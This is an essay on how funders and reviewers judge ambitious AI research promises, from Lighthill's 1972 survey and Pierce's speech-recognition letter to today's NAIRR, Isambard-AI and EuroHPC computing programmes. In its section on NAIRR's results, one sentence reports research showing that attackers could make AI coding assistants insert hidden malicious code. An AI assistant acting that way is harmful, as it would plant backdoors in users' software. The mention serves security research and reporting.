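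This reply is probably right in part, but the citations support it less than they seem to. *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications* notes that researchers spend 20 to 34 days writing a biomedical application and may well reuse its wording in their papers. The same adjectives could then attract both the reviewers and the later readers who cite the work. Novelty is also different from feasibility. Simon's forecasts of 1957 were highly novel, but a funder still had to ask whether anyone could fulfil them in ten years.

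Even if promotional words mark novelty now, they will become a less reliable sign of it once every applicant uses them. A funder could settle much of the question with an experiment that gives some reviewers the original application and others a version with neutral synonyms, then compares the scores. Qiu and colleagues call for experiments on what causes the link, because their own study can't show this.

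### How far reviewers agree

Promotional wording can more easily influence reviewers when they cannot reliably recognise the best proposals. In 2018 Pier and colleagues tested reviewers' reliability by asking 43 of them to assess 25 real NIH applications under conditions much like the agency's own. Two reviewers' scores for the same application were no more alike than scores for different applications.

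All 25 applications had eventually won grants, some after revision, so the reviewers were ranking good proposals against each other, which is harder than telling good from bad. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether a poorer application deserved funding in 81 to 82 per cent of cases, but in only 33 to 35 per cent for the top applications. Pairs with more expertise agreed no more often.

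Other studies measure agreement on a scale where 1 means reviewers always give a proposal the same score and values near 0 mean their scores are almost unrelated. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* cites values of 0.18 to 0.37 for nine programmes at the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and 0.38 to 0.55 for the Austrian Science Fund. But *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* found generally very high agreement in a European Union scheme, even before the reviewers met to discuss their scores.

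Choosing reviewers differently may not help much. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and looked for links between agreement and factors such as the reviewers' experience, expertise and similarity to each other. They found several links, but most were small.

Some disagreement among reviewers is useful. As *Registered report protocol* argues, no reviewer knows a whole field, and a funder invites several because they will notice different things. Brooks and Everett were right when they disagreed with the rest of the Defense Science Board. A funder that only averages the scores loses the reasons behind an unusually low one.

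Disagreement among reviewers can lead a panel to reject a sound proposal as easily as to accept an unsound one, so it does not by itself favour inflated claims. But it does help applicants who keep resubmitting. Suppose an unsound proposal has a 10 per cent chance with any one panel, and its author sends it to five panels that judge independently. The chance that at least one accepts it is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41 per cent. If reviewers always agreed, the second panel would reject it for the same reasons as the first.

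### Proposals written with AI

Since the end of 2022, applicants have been able to get fluent, confident prose from an AI model at almost no cost. Naser (2026), in *LLM Signals in Funded Grants*, searched 221,425 summaries of funded grants for 68 words and phrases that such models overuse. After the release of ChatGPT, the frequency of these terms rose by 52 per cent at the NSF, 27 per cent at the NIH and 54 per cent at the British funder UK Research and Innovation. At the NSF, computer science was among the fields with the largest increases.

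This shows that researchers use AI to write successful applications, but not that AI makes those applications succeed. In *The Rise of Large Language Models*, Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing whether it does, using about 5,700 confidential applications from two American universities, including rejected ones. They compared each researcher's applications with one another, so that differences in ability between researchers would not distort the result. At the NIH, a researcher's chance of success was about four percentage points higher for applications with a lot of AI-written text than for those with little. At the NSF, they found no clear difference.

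Applications with more AI-written text were also closer in content to work that the same agency had recently funded. The similarity seems to lie in the ideas and not only the style, because when Qian and colleagues had an AI model rewrite summaries from 2021, their measure of distinctiveness hardly changed. They warn that applicants may simply use AI more often for their safer projects.

If AI does make proposals more conventional, it poses a different problem from grand promises, because reviewers can more easily miss an unsound project that resembles last year's successful ones than a claim that machines will soon do everything. Promotional language is also harder to defend as a sign of novelty when AI can add it to any proposal.

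The NIH announced in July 2025 that it would not treat applications "substantially developed by AI" as the applicant's original work. Counting telltale words is a poor way to enforce such a rule. By 2026 these words were much less common at the NSF and UK Research and Innovation than at their peak, and Naser could not tell whether researchers were using AI less, hiding it better or using newer models that write differently.

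## How reviewers' own forecasts turned out

A reviewer who rejects a grand promise is also making a forecast, which later events can prove wrong. Funders can err by funding an unsound promise or refusing a sound one. A promise is sound if, on the evidence available at the time, the chance of success multiplied by the value of success is greater than the cost. Luck can still make a sound promise fail or an unsound one come true.

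### When a probable failure deserves money

Suppose a programme costs 100 and would be worth 2,000 if it succeeded. If *p* is the chance of success, the funder should support it when

*p* × 2,000 > 100

which means when *p* is above 5 per cent. A reviewer who puts the chance at 10 per cent is right that the programme will probably fail, but wrong to recommend refusing it. A funder that backed 100 such programmes would spend 10,000 and could expect about ten successes worth 20,000. A reviewer who rejected them all would be right about 90 of them and would cost the funder a net gain of 10,000.

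The threshold depends on the value of success, which the applicant usually estimates. If success is really worth 500, the threshold rises to 20 per cent. If the applicant claims it is worth 200,000, the threshold falls to 0.05 per cent, and no reviewer can tell a chance of 0.05 per cent from one of 0.01 per cent. A large enough promise can justify almost any grant this way, so a funder has to question the claimed value as well as the chance. Most funders also have more good proposals than they can fund. If the next best project would return three times its cost, this one needs a 15 per cent chance to match it.

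Politicians and auditors notice more easily when a funder supports a programme that fails than when it refuses one that would have succeeded. The failure appears in the accounts, but a refusal leaves almost no evidence of a mistake unless somebody else later pays for the work.

### Lighthill's forecasts in 1997 and now

James Lighthill finished his survey of AI in July 1972. He forecast 25 years ahead and refused to base any decision on speculation about the years after 2000, so 1997 is the fairest date for judging his forecasts.

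| Subject | Lighthill's view in 1972 | In 1997 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General systems that learn and organise a large body of knowledge | None before 2000 | Right | Such systems exist, but he made no forecast for this period |
| Handwriting | "Completely out of reach" | Wrong: banks had machines that read handwritten amounts on cheques | Wrong |
| Speech | Programs could learn from many speakers only with a tiny vocabulary, such as the ten digits | Wrong: Sphinx had done it with 997 words by 1989 | Wrong |
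| Translation | Poor prospects for a program versatile enough to sell | Partly right: programs were on sale, but their output was rough | Wrong |
| Chess | No dated forecast, but he took club-level play as a sign that general machine intelligence was remote | A computer beat the world champion | Programs can learn the game by playing themselves |
| AI as one field | It would break up and join the fields that used it | Partly right: speech, vision and language had largely separate methods | Wrong: neural networks are common to all three |

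Lighthill was right that general machine intelligence was not near, which was the most important question before the Science Research Council. The scientists who wrote to him that it might arrive in the 1980s were wrong. He was also right that the 1970s were too early to start work on programs that would teach pupils by conversing with them. His forecasts about particular tasks were much less accurate, although he had expected specialised work to succeed where general work failed.

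Chess turned out to be a poor guide to progress towards general intelligence. Lighthill had suggested that anyone choosing between his view and the optimists' should look at chess programs. When Deep Blue beat Kasparov in May 1997, two months before the 25 years were up, general intelligence was still remote. Deep Blue relied on speed and human chess knowledge, as the programs of 1972 had.

His largest mistake was to assume that people would have to supply a program's knowledge. In a book excerpt published by Fortune (2026), Robert Wright quotes a 2018 lecture by the neural network researcher Geoffrey Hinton, who said that language systems work much better when people put in no linguistic knowledge. The systems acquire plenty of it from text.

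Lighthill's handwriting forecast was wrong but reasonable, since even printed characters had proved surprisingly difficult by 1972. His judgement on speech was worse. He wrote in his symposium with colleagues that the large sums spent on recognising ordinary speech had been "wholly wasted", and he blamed the combinatorial explosion for the limits on learning. But words share a small stock of sounds, so a program that learns the sounds, as Sphinx did, does not have to learn every word separately. Linguists already knew about these shared sounds, though nobody in 1972 had shown that a computer could use them so well.

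Lighthill's forecast that the field would break up was the one most closely tied to his advice. McCarthy wrote in 1990 that nobody had ever accepted Lighthill's three categories. Specialists did drift apart for a time, but a council that had permanently organised its grants by those categories would have been poorly prepared when one method began to work for speech, pictures and text.

### Pierce's attack on speech recognition

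In 1969, John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories, who had chaired the ALPAC committee on machine translation, published a letter, "Whither Speech Recognition?", in the Journal of the Acoustical Society of America. He wrote in the abstract, reproduced in a set of slides (IEEE, 2021), that general-purpose recognition "seems far away" and that special-purpose recognition was "severely limited".

*Whither Speech Recognition?* (Furui, 2015) summarises Pierce's argument that people hear very little of what others say to them and fill in the rest from memory. On a noisy train, for example, native English speakers can follow a conversation that a foreigner fluent in English cannot. Pierce concluded that a general speech recogniser would need the intelligence and linguistic knowledge of a native speaker. He also complained that the researchers were collecting experiences instead of doing experiments.

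His description of the technology was accurate. In 1967, Science News had reported on a promising IBM device that recognised the words "one" to "nine". He was also right that general speech recognition was far away. In 1994, 25 years after the letter, the best systems worked well on speech read aloud but still poorly on ordinary conversation.

Limited speech recognition systems improved much sooner than Pierce's tone suggested. In 1976 Harpy recognised 1,011 words, although only in sentences that followed a fixed grammar. By 1989 Pierce's own laboratory was studying recognisers for commands and for routing telephone calls, according to *Speech Recognition Research At AT&T Bell Laboratories* (1989).

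Pierce was wrong that a machine would need a native speaker's intelligence to take dictation. Later dictation systems understood nothing and relied on statistics about sounds and about which words tend to follow each other. However, he was right that a recogniser has to guess, and the word-order statistics gave the machine some of the help that a listener gets from memory.

Furui writes that the letter led Bell Laboratories to stop its speech recognition research, which resumed some years later when Itakura, a researcher from the Japanese telephone company NTT, arrived. Church (2007), in *A Pendulum Swung Too Far*, says that the letter discouraged funding more widely, but ARPA began its speech programme only two years later. The National Research Council later counted speech recognition among the successes of federal support for AI.

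Pierce's complaint about poor experiments was probably the best part of the letter. It justified demanding better experiments, as DARPA did in the 1980s with its shared tests, but not stopping the research.

### Neural networks before and after 1969

Church groups Pierce with two other critics, the linguist Noam Chomsky and Marvin Minsky of MIT. All three identified real limits of methods that researchers later revived with great success. Minsky criticised neural networks, which consist of many simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. Researchers train these networks on examples instead of writing rules for them.

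Frank Rosenblatt of Cornell University developed the perceptron, an early kind of neural network, in the late 1950s with money from the Office of Naval Research. In 1969 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, which proved that networks with a single layer of adjustable connections could not learn certain tasks.

One such task is "exclusive or", in which a unit must switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is on. The unit adds *w*₁ if the first input is on and *w*₂ if the second is on, and it switches on if the total exceeds a threshold *t*. The proof takes three steps:

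1. The unit must stay off when both inputs are off, so *t* cannot be below zero.
2. It must switch on for either input alone, so *w*₁ and *w*₂ must each be greater than *t*.
3. Both are therefore positive, and their sum is also greater than *t*. The unit switches on when both inputs are on, which is the wrong answer.

An extra layer removes the problem. One unit detects that at least one input is on, another detects that both are on, and a third switches on if the first is on and the second is off. But in 1969 nobody had a good way to train a network with several layers. Minsky and Papert were pessimistic about such networks, but this was an intuition they had not proved. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, considers this the weakest part of their case, yet many readers took Minsky and Papert's book as a verdict on all neural networks.

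The book may have prolonged the shortage of money, but it did not cause it. The Stanford Research Institute's neural network funding ran out in 1966. Marvin Denicoff, an official at the Office of Naval Research, told Olazaran that Rosenblatt had failed to attract larger sums well before the book appeared. The office could offer $40,000 or $50,000. ARPA could offer hundreds of thousands or even millions, but Rosenblatt was not promising it a large practical result. A Cornell colleague, however, said that Rosenblatt had received hundreds of thousands of dollars a year until the Mansfield Amendment ended that funding.

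Minsky and Papert were experts with a stake in the outcome. They worked on programs that manipulate symbols, the approach ARPA favoured, and said they had written the book partly because they thought research on neural networks was wasting money and effort.

The officials who refused Rosenblatt a very large machine probably judged well. Marshall Yovits, who had managed his early grants, thought such a machine would have been pointless with the electronics of the time. A reader commenting on *The Perceptron Controversy* argued similarly that networks would have needed an unaffordable amount of silicon. However, even a slim chance of success would have justified small grants to find a way of training several layers, because they would have cost little and the exclusive-or problem had shown exactly what an extra layer could add.

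Some of this work continued, more of it in Europe than in the United States. Lighthill was sceptical about general AI, but in 1972 he cautiously supported this work, which used the method that eventually produced it. He saw potential value in studies of networks that might classify things or generalise from examples, though he preferred research that kept close to the biology of the brain.

### DARPA's study and the smaller programme

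In the mid-1980s David Rumelhart and his colleagues showed that back-propagation could train networks with several layers. The method works backwards from the error in the output and adjusts each connection to reduce that error. Interest grew so quickly that a 1987 conference in San Diego drew between 1,500 and 2,000 people, and DARPA commissioned a study of the field.

MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989) describes five months of work and about 250 presentations. Bernard Widrow of Stanford, who had built neural networks in the 1960s, directed the study, and many of the field's leading proponents sat on its panels. He became president of the International Neural Network Society the same year, so he had a stake in the field's success. But he warned that hype "casts a dark shadow" over the field and said that its worth still had to be proven. The panels also heard from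 Minsky and the physicist Richard Feynman, who asked what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other techniques did the same jobs.

The study led to a proposal for an eight-year, $390 million programme. Widrow had reportedly wanted five times as much. Jasper Lupo, the DARPA manager who had commissioned the study, told a conference that the technology was "more important than the atom bomb".

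DARPA approved $33 million, to be spent over 28 months according to Olazaran, or 17 according to a news brief in the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Over 28 months, that was about $14 million a year instead of the proposed $49 million a year. According to The Scientist's *Funding Briefs*, the programme was to compare the speed, accuracy and cost of neural networks with those of other methods, and to help decide whether to invest long term. This was close to answering Feynman's third question.

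A small trial can reduce both kinds of error. Suppose the programme that costs 100 and might be worth 2,000 has a 4 per cent chance of success. Funding it outright loses 20 on average. If a trial costing 10 could show for certain whether the programme would work, the funder would go ahead 4 per cent of the time and gain 1,900 each time. After the cost of the trial, the average gain would be 66. Real trials are much less certain, and a trial of small networks could mislead a funder if only very large ones worked well.

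Craig Fields, then DARPA's deputy director of research, saw this difficulty and called the programme a gamble on the belief that large networks would do well on large problems even though small ones did little on small problems. He admitted that the theory was not good enough to support this. The belief proved correct, but only after more than 20 years and with computers far more powerful than any in 1988. Lupo's view that neural networks would be the next major advance in computing was therefore right about the technology but much too early. DARPA's caution still looks reasonable, because an eight-year programme would have ended in the mid-1990s, long before computers were powerful enough.

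### What CIFAR backed in 2004

Hinton belonged to the first programme of CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that brings together scientists from different fields. The programme, on AI and robotics, began in 1983. CIFAR's *Our Story* recounts that he returned in the early 2000s convinced that neural networks could learn far more than they had so far.

In 2004 the institute accepted a proposal from Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, David Fleet and others for a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. Its aims, quoted in CIFAR (2024), were to "fully realize" how the brain learns and interprets what it sees, and to build machines that learn in similar ways. Hinton led the programme for ten years. Its members included Bengio and Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with him, as well as neuroscientists, physicists and psychologists.

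This was a grand promise, though CIFAR's account gives no deadline for it. The first half remains unfulfilled, because nobody yet fully understands how the brain learns. The second half has succeeded on an enormous scale, if "similar" is read loosely. Counting only the aims met would give CIFAR a score of 50 per cent, even though the programme may be one of the best research investments any funder has made.

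It is less clear how much of this success CIFAR caused. Its own account may be biased, because it sponsored the work and is proud of it. The field also needed faster chips and large datasets, which came from elsewhere. Hinton and his colleagues would probably have continued without the programme, but perhaps with fewer students and collaborators.

### Scored forecasts of recent progress

Lighthill and Pierce rarely attached numbers to their forecasts, so the forecasts are hard to score. Forecasters of recent AI progress often give numbers. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened and found that most people had expected too little progress.

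| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32 per cent by the end of 2026 | 94 per cent by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23 per cent by the end of 2026 | 53 per cent by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time, in hours of human work | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
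| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Solution of a major unsolved problem in mathematics | AI researchers: about 2054 | 2026 |

Superforecasters (people with the best records of predicting geopolitical events) and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that when a leader promised something within six months, a listener should have expected it in six to 18 months.

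The median answer in a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers was 2054. Todd himself had given such a solution only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, did predict the progress in mathematics in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

Todd identifies two mistakes in his early forecasts. He assumed that progress, which had sped up in 2024, would partly slow down again. He also treated a rise in a score from 2 to 4 per cent as the same amount of progress as a rise from 10 to 12. If a score doubles at a steady rate, going from 2 to 4 is equivalent to going from 10 to 20.

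Several of these wrong forecasts may reflect a single mistake, because anyone who failed to expect the faster trend would have been too low on almost every technical measure. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. By September 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked only one correct, that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The four misses included Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Hinton's prediction that AI would replace radiologists.

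The ledger collects the "loudest" public predictions, so it selects the most extreme ones. It also counts a forecast that comes true a year late as a miss. Todd looked mainly at forecasts that organisers had collected from many people, which are usually more moderate. Both results can be right if a few famous people promise too much while most forecasters expect too little.

### Experts, outsiders and interested parties

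No group has consistently made the best forecasts. Lighthill, an outsider, forecast more accurately than the specialists who wrote to him in 1972. In 1988 the neural network researchers, who wanted DARPA's money, understood the long-term potential better than their critics but expected results too soon. In 2025 and 2026 company leaders had the most to gain from optimism, but their forecasts were the most accurate, perhaps partly because they see new models first.

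The speed of progress explains much of this. Enthusiasts look wiser than sceptics when a field moves fast, and the reverse is true when it moves slowly, even if neither group has changed its reasoning. Eighteen months of rapid progress therefore cannot show that company leaders are good forecasters in general. Judging that would also require their record in slow periods, and the promises made for AI in the 1960s and 1980s suggest it would be poor.

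A forecaster can also avoid error by predicting very little. In 1990 McCarthy expected human-level performance in all domains to take between 5 and 500 years. He was honest about how little he knew, but the range was too wide to help anyone choose between two grants.

Hindsight distorts the comparison further, because historians remember the refusals that turned out to be mistakes. If reviewers refuse 100 programmes that each have a 10 per cent chance of success, historians will write about the ten or so that would have worked, and the reviewers will seem to have been wrong every time. Denicoff had heard many researchers say that they would have succeeded with one more year and another million dollars. That claim turned out to be plausible for neural network researchers, but few people now remember the others who made it.

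Rosenblatt's work shows how hard it was for an official in 1966 to predict which research would succeed. In the 1960s he studied perceptrons, tested whether memories could be transferred between rats, and looked for a way to detect planets around other stars from changes in starlight. The memory work came to nothing, but astronomers have since found thousands of planets by watching stars dim, and neural networks have transformed computing.

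Technical forecasts may also be a poor guide to a programme's value. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that forecasters with excellent records on AI's capabilities have done much worse on politics, economics and culture. Hinton, for example, was right about neural networks for decades but wrong about radiologists. Funders need to forecast both the technology and how people will use it, because the chance of success depends mostly on the first and the value of success depends on the second.

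AI may soon give funders more help with forecasting. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. It is still unclear how well they answer conditional questions, which are about how one event would change the chance of another. Funders need answers to conditional questions because they have to judge how much more likely a result becomes if they pay for the work.

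## How public computing programmes are judged today

Most of the funders in the earlier cases gave researchers money. In the 2020s governments have also set up public programmes that give them computing time, because few universities can afford enough of the chips that modern AI needs. Reviewers decide whether a project deserves computing time, and they have fairly clear criteria for doing so. It is harder for a government to decide whether the whole programme deserves its budget, because governments have promised growth and faster science, while officials mostly count users and projects.

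The main American programme is the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR). The National Science Foundation launched it as a pilot in January 2024 with other federal agencies and companies such as Nvidia and Microsoft. It mostly gives researchers time on computers that universities, government laboratories and companies already run, and also offers access to commercial AI models.

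### A request in three pages

Michael and Middelkoop (2025), in *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, explain the procedure to applicants:

1. A team submits a proposal of up to three pages, at any time of year.
2. At least two reviewers assess it in a roughly monthly round.
3. A committee with a member from every organisation that supplies resources matches the successful proposals to machines. It may change the machine or reduce the amount.
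4. The team hears within three months and can start one to three weeks later.
5. It has 12 months to use the time, must make its results public and has to report on its progress.

The reviewers apply six criteria. To see what these can reveal, suppose that four materials scientists at a state university apply for a project called Lantern. Their AI model would read the chemistry literature and suggest new battery materials. They also write that within ten years such models will replace most trial and error in materials laboratories. They want to train the model 60 times, at 400 GPU-hours a time, and they add a fifth for failed runs. (A GPU is the type of chip that does most AI work, and a GPU-hour is the use of one for an hour.)

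60 × 400 × 1.2 = 28,800 GPU-hours

| Criterion | What Lantern's team can offer |
|---|---|
| Fit with the focus areas | AI for scientific discovery is on the list |
| Readiness and near-term progress | The code and data are ready, and a student can start in two weeks |
| Feasibility of the technical approach | A version one-eighth the size worked |
| Need for the resource | The university's eight older chips, at half the speed, would take 300 days |
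| Team's knowledge and experience | Two members have trained similar models on a similar machine |
| Resource estimate and its justification | The calculation above, with a timed test to support the figure of 400 |

The reviewers approve Lantern. The machine is busy, so the committee offers 20,000 GPU-hours, which is enough for 50 runs if none of them fail.

Nobody has had to decide whether AI will replace trial and error in ten years. The closest criterion, feasibility, concerns only the next 12 months' work. The team could probably delete its prediction without changing the decision, but a mistake in the calculation might lead to rejection. Michael and Middelkoop list "grant proposal language" among the common reasons for failure, and ask for evidence of readiness without a long list of achievements. The promotional words that seem to help grant applicants are therefore much less useful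 here.

A narrow review is reasonable for a small request. At a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour, Lantern's original request would be worth about $58,000, and the model may be useful even if the ten-year prediction is wrong. Another funder has probably reviewed the science already, because the pilot does not pay for the research itself and NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* says applicants should have funding from elsewhere. But the same page sets no upper limit on requests, and a narrow review is harder to justify as requests get larger. The agency that funded the research and the computing reviewers may each have assumed that the other would check whether the method works at full size.

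### What a correct calculation can hide

Michael and Middelkoop compare the review of a resource estimate to "grading a math problem". In their example of a poor request, a team asks for 18,000 hours on computers with four GPUs each, or 72,000 GPU-hours. The team cites four earlier pieces of work that took at most 5,600 GPU-hours in total, and doesn't explain why it now needs nearly 13 times as much. According to the pilot's list, the requested machine has 48 of these GPUs, so the request would have occupied all of them for two months.

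One example rated excellent comes from a team that runs a public data service and wants to use an OpenAI model. OpenAI charges for the model by the token, a piece of text often shorter than a word. The team expects to send 50 million tokens a month at $5 per million and receive 75 million at $15 per million. It gives the monthly cost as $1,335, but these figures add up to $1,375.

The assumption behind the estimate matters much more than that slip. The service has about a million users a month, each making several queries, so the estimate allows each user 75 tokens of answers a month, or about 55 words for all their queries. A reviewer who checked only the multiplication would miss that the service would need many times more tokens unless most queries never reach the model.

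DARPA's estimates of the computing power its self-driving vehicle would need had a similar limitation. A resource estimate shows that a team understands its own program, but it is much weaker evidence that the program will discover anything.

### How policy and partners affect the choice

The criteria have barely changed since 2024, but the focus areas have. The NAIRR Pilot's first call prioritised safe, secure and trustworthy AI, including research on controlling bias. By May 2024, the list also covered cancer treatment, farming, manufacturing and the climate, according to the Argonne Leadership Computing Facility's *NAIRR Program*. The 2025 list is shorter and begins with AI methods for scientific discovery, although that entry also mentions interpretability, security and trust. A government may set priorities for its own computers, but a rejected team cannot always tell whether reviewers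 found its work weak or officials had changed the focus areas.

The companies that donate resources also have some influence, since each has a member on the matching committee. This could be awkward for a researcher who wants to study the faults of a donor's product. Applicants who request only government-funded machines can ask the committee to hide their proposals from the other partners. This is a sensible protection, but it doesn't help researchers who need a donor's model. Brandi Geurkink of the Coalition for Independent Technology Research told Tech Brew (2025) that such programmes can help researchers if they include measures to keep the work independent.

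### Access rules in Britain and Europe

Britain's AI Research Resource includes the Isambard-AI supercomputer in Bristol, which has 5,448 advanced AI chips, and a smaller machine in Cambridge. The resource uses distributed peer review, in which applicants review each other's proposals. *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance*, updated in June 2026, requires each applicant to assess up to five other proposals within three or four weeks. Anyone who doesn't, or who gives consistently poor scores without good reason, loses their own application. Applicants may not use generative AI to write their reviews.

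They award one to five stars on the basis of four criteria:

- fit with the call's priorities, and highly credible outcomes
- ambition, novelty or an opportunity that would not exist without the machine
- previous use of GPUs, and evidence that the research cannot progress without more
- responsible research and ethics

The American list does not include ambition. Lantern's ten-year prediction did not help it in the United States but might earn it a star in Britain, although reviewers should also ask whether the outcome is credible. The British rules leave more room for bold projects, but they also make it more tempting to exaggerate.

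Applicants also compete with the people they review. If a proposal has five reviews and one rival gives it two stars instead of four, its average falls by 0.4, which could decide a close contest. But the rival gains little in a large call. With 100 applicants, marking down five proposals leaves 94 other competitors unaffected. The incentive to cheat is strongest in small, specialised calls, where the reviewers are also likely to know most about the subject.

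The European Union's AI Factories are centres that combine a publicly funded supercomputer with staff who help people use it. EuroHPC, the body that runs Europe's shared supercomputers, had selected 19 by October 2025. They mainly serve businesses, and are free for start-ups and small firms to use for research and innovation. In the United States, by contrast, a start-up needs a federal grant to be eligible for NAIRR.

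A firm chooses one of three routes according to the size of its request. A small "playground" grant lets beginners try a machine, a "fast lane" grant provides up to 50,000 GPU-hours, and larger requests get a fuller assessment. If Lantern's scientists formed a European start-up, their 28,800 GPU-hours would fit into the fast lane, where EuroHPC aims to decide within days. That would leave even less time to discuss their prediction than in the United States. The speed helps young firms, but it means the programme accepts some weak projects.

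### What governments promised and what they count

Allocation reviewers can safely ignore large promises because each grant is small, but the governments that pay for the programmes have to consider those promises, which are the reason for the budget.

| Programme | Main promises | What officials mostly count |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR | Faster discovery, more AI specialists, wider access, more trustworthy AI | Projects, students, states reached, resources in use |
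| Britain's AI Research Resource | Growth, national capability, 20 times the capacity by 2030 | Computing capacity, projects |
| Europe's AI Factories | Competitive start-ups, less dependence on foreign technology | Sites, machines, users |
| US Genesis Mission | Twice the productivity and impact of American science and engineering in ten years | Yearly reports on use and results |

The two right-hand columns match best for access and capacity, and worst for growth, discovery and independence. These larger aims take years to achieve and have many other causes, so officials understandably count what they can. But they risk presenting the count as evidence that the larger promise has been met.

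NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* says the programme "is demonstrating" how a national approach can speed up discovery. It cites as evidence more than 600 research teams, 6,000 students and five selected projects. Two of the five project accounts give a specific finding. One team showed that attackers could make AI coding assistants insert hidden malicious code, and another that AI models can untie simple knots in a simulation but do worse as the knots get harder. The other three accounts mainly describe what a tool does or could do for farmers, doctors or scientists. All five projects may be excellent, but five selected successes from more than 600 teams would be compatible with almost any overall success rate.

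### A permanent centre before an evaluation

In September 2026 the NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a "sustained national capability". The San Diego Supercomputer Center leads the operations centre, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center as partner. Government Executive (2026) reported that the pilot had been due to expire in January 2026 and was becoming a permanent part of the NSF's research infrastructure.

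Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, puts the centre's funding at $35 million for five years, so the word "permanent" needs some qualification. NSF's call for proposals, *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025), makes continued funding depend on performance, priorities and available money. It also rules out using the award to buy or run the computers on which researchers do their work. The centre will instead run a website, train users and coordinate suppliers. The task force that designed the programme for Congress had proposed $2.6 billion over six years, most of it for the resources themselves.

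The decision to continue came before any evaluation could have influenced it. In its *Annual Evaluation Plan* (2025), published in May 2025, NSF said that, if it had the resources, it would evaluate the pilot during the 2026 financial year, which began on 1 October 2025. It had already published its call for the operations centre on 2 September. The evaluators were to choose between studying lessons for the full programme and studying early breakthroughs, in only one subject area, and were not asked whether the programme should continue.

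This order has a good defence. Researchers were using the pilot, and closing it for a year to wait for an evaluation would have wasted the relationships and systems the NSF had built. An evaluation that improves the design is also useful. But the plan mentions only interviews, documents and descriptive analysis, with no comparison group, so even a very favourable result would not show the programme's net effect.

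The new centre will have an interim review after 24 months. It must first draw up its own measures of success, which it will refine with the NSF. The agency's suggestions include users, students, geographical reach, patents, start-ups and jobs. The NSF says the measures should relate to all four of the programme's goals, but none of these suggestions concerns the fourth, which is to advance the interpretability, security and trustworthiness of AI.

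Another suggested measure is the rise in the share of papers at leading AI conferences that acknowledge NAIRR. That share could rise without any extra papers if researchers who would have used a university computer used NAIRR instead and acknowledged it.

The NSF could estimate the programme's net effect fairly cheaply because it has refused some applicants. *Overview of NSF's Office of Advanced Cyberinfrastructure* (Antypas, 2025) reports that the NSF had received more than 600 requests and approved about 350 by April 2025. Some of the rest were presumably still under review, but others had been refused. An evaluator could compare teams that were narrowly approved with teams that were narrowly refused. Suppose 70 per cent of the first group publish a useful result within two years, and 55 per cent of the second group do so despite being refused. The programme would then deserve credit for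 15 projects in every 100, although its annual report could truthfully list 70. Britain could make the same comparison using its star ratings.

A bill introduced in the US Congress (2025) would require performance indicators for NAIRR, a check against them at least once a year and a public report. This would be an improvement, provided someone other than the operator chose the indicators. Auditors have so far paid more attention to related subjects. Britain's National Audit Office, for instance, reported in 2024 on government departments' own use of AI.

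### Demand and supply

NAIRR approves about 58 per cent of applications, while the Novo Nordisk Foundation funds 17 per cent. The higher rate does not necessarily mean that NAIRR is more generous, because a committee can approve a project but give it fewer hours than it needs. A request for 500 GPU-hours also counts the same as one for 500,000. To measure unmet demand, the NSF would have to publish both the hours that worthy projects requested and the hours they received.

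Antypas also reported that 80 per cent of the partners' resources were in use. That may mean that four-fifths of the donated services had at least one user, which would be a much weaker claim than saying the machines were busy 80 per cent of the time. Neither measure would show whether the work was valuable.

The totals also vary with what people count. In September 2026 the NSF cited over 800 research projects, while Bruch cited about 900 research teams and educators. About fourteen months earlier, the comparable figure for teams and educators was just over 400. Demand is plainly growing, but the computing time is free, so high demand is weak evidence of need, as the ALPAC committee argued about free translation. One way to find out how much users value the time would be to ask refused applicants whether they bought it elsewhere, did a smaller project or gave up.

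### The case that access is the goal

Supporters can answer much of this criticism by saying that a public computing programme need not promise breakthroughs. The NAIRR Task Force (2023) described an "access divide" that limits who can do AI research and which ideas they pursue. On this view, the programme's goal is to widen access, and the number of users measures that directly. A town can likewise judge a public library by who uses it, without calculating what each book contributed to the economy.

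This is the most convincing case for NAIRR. It also fits the programme's scale, since a few thousand GPU-hours can change what a small college is able to teach or study. The knot research used one of the pilot's start-up allocations, which are small grants for trying out a machine, and the team presented the work at a leading AI conference.

If access is the goal, officials should count the people who would otherwise have had none. A count of all teams served treats a team at Stanford the same as a team at a community college. The selection criteria may also favour teams that already have access, because American reviewers look for experience at a similar scale and British reviewers look for previous use of GPUs. Somebody who has never had access to a large machine will find it hard to show either.

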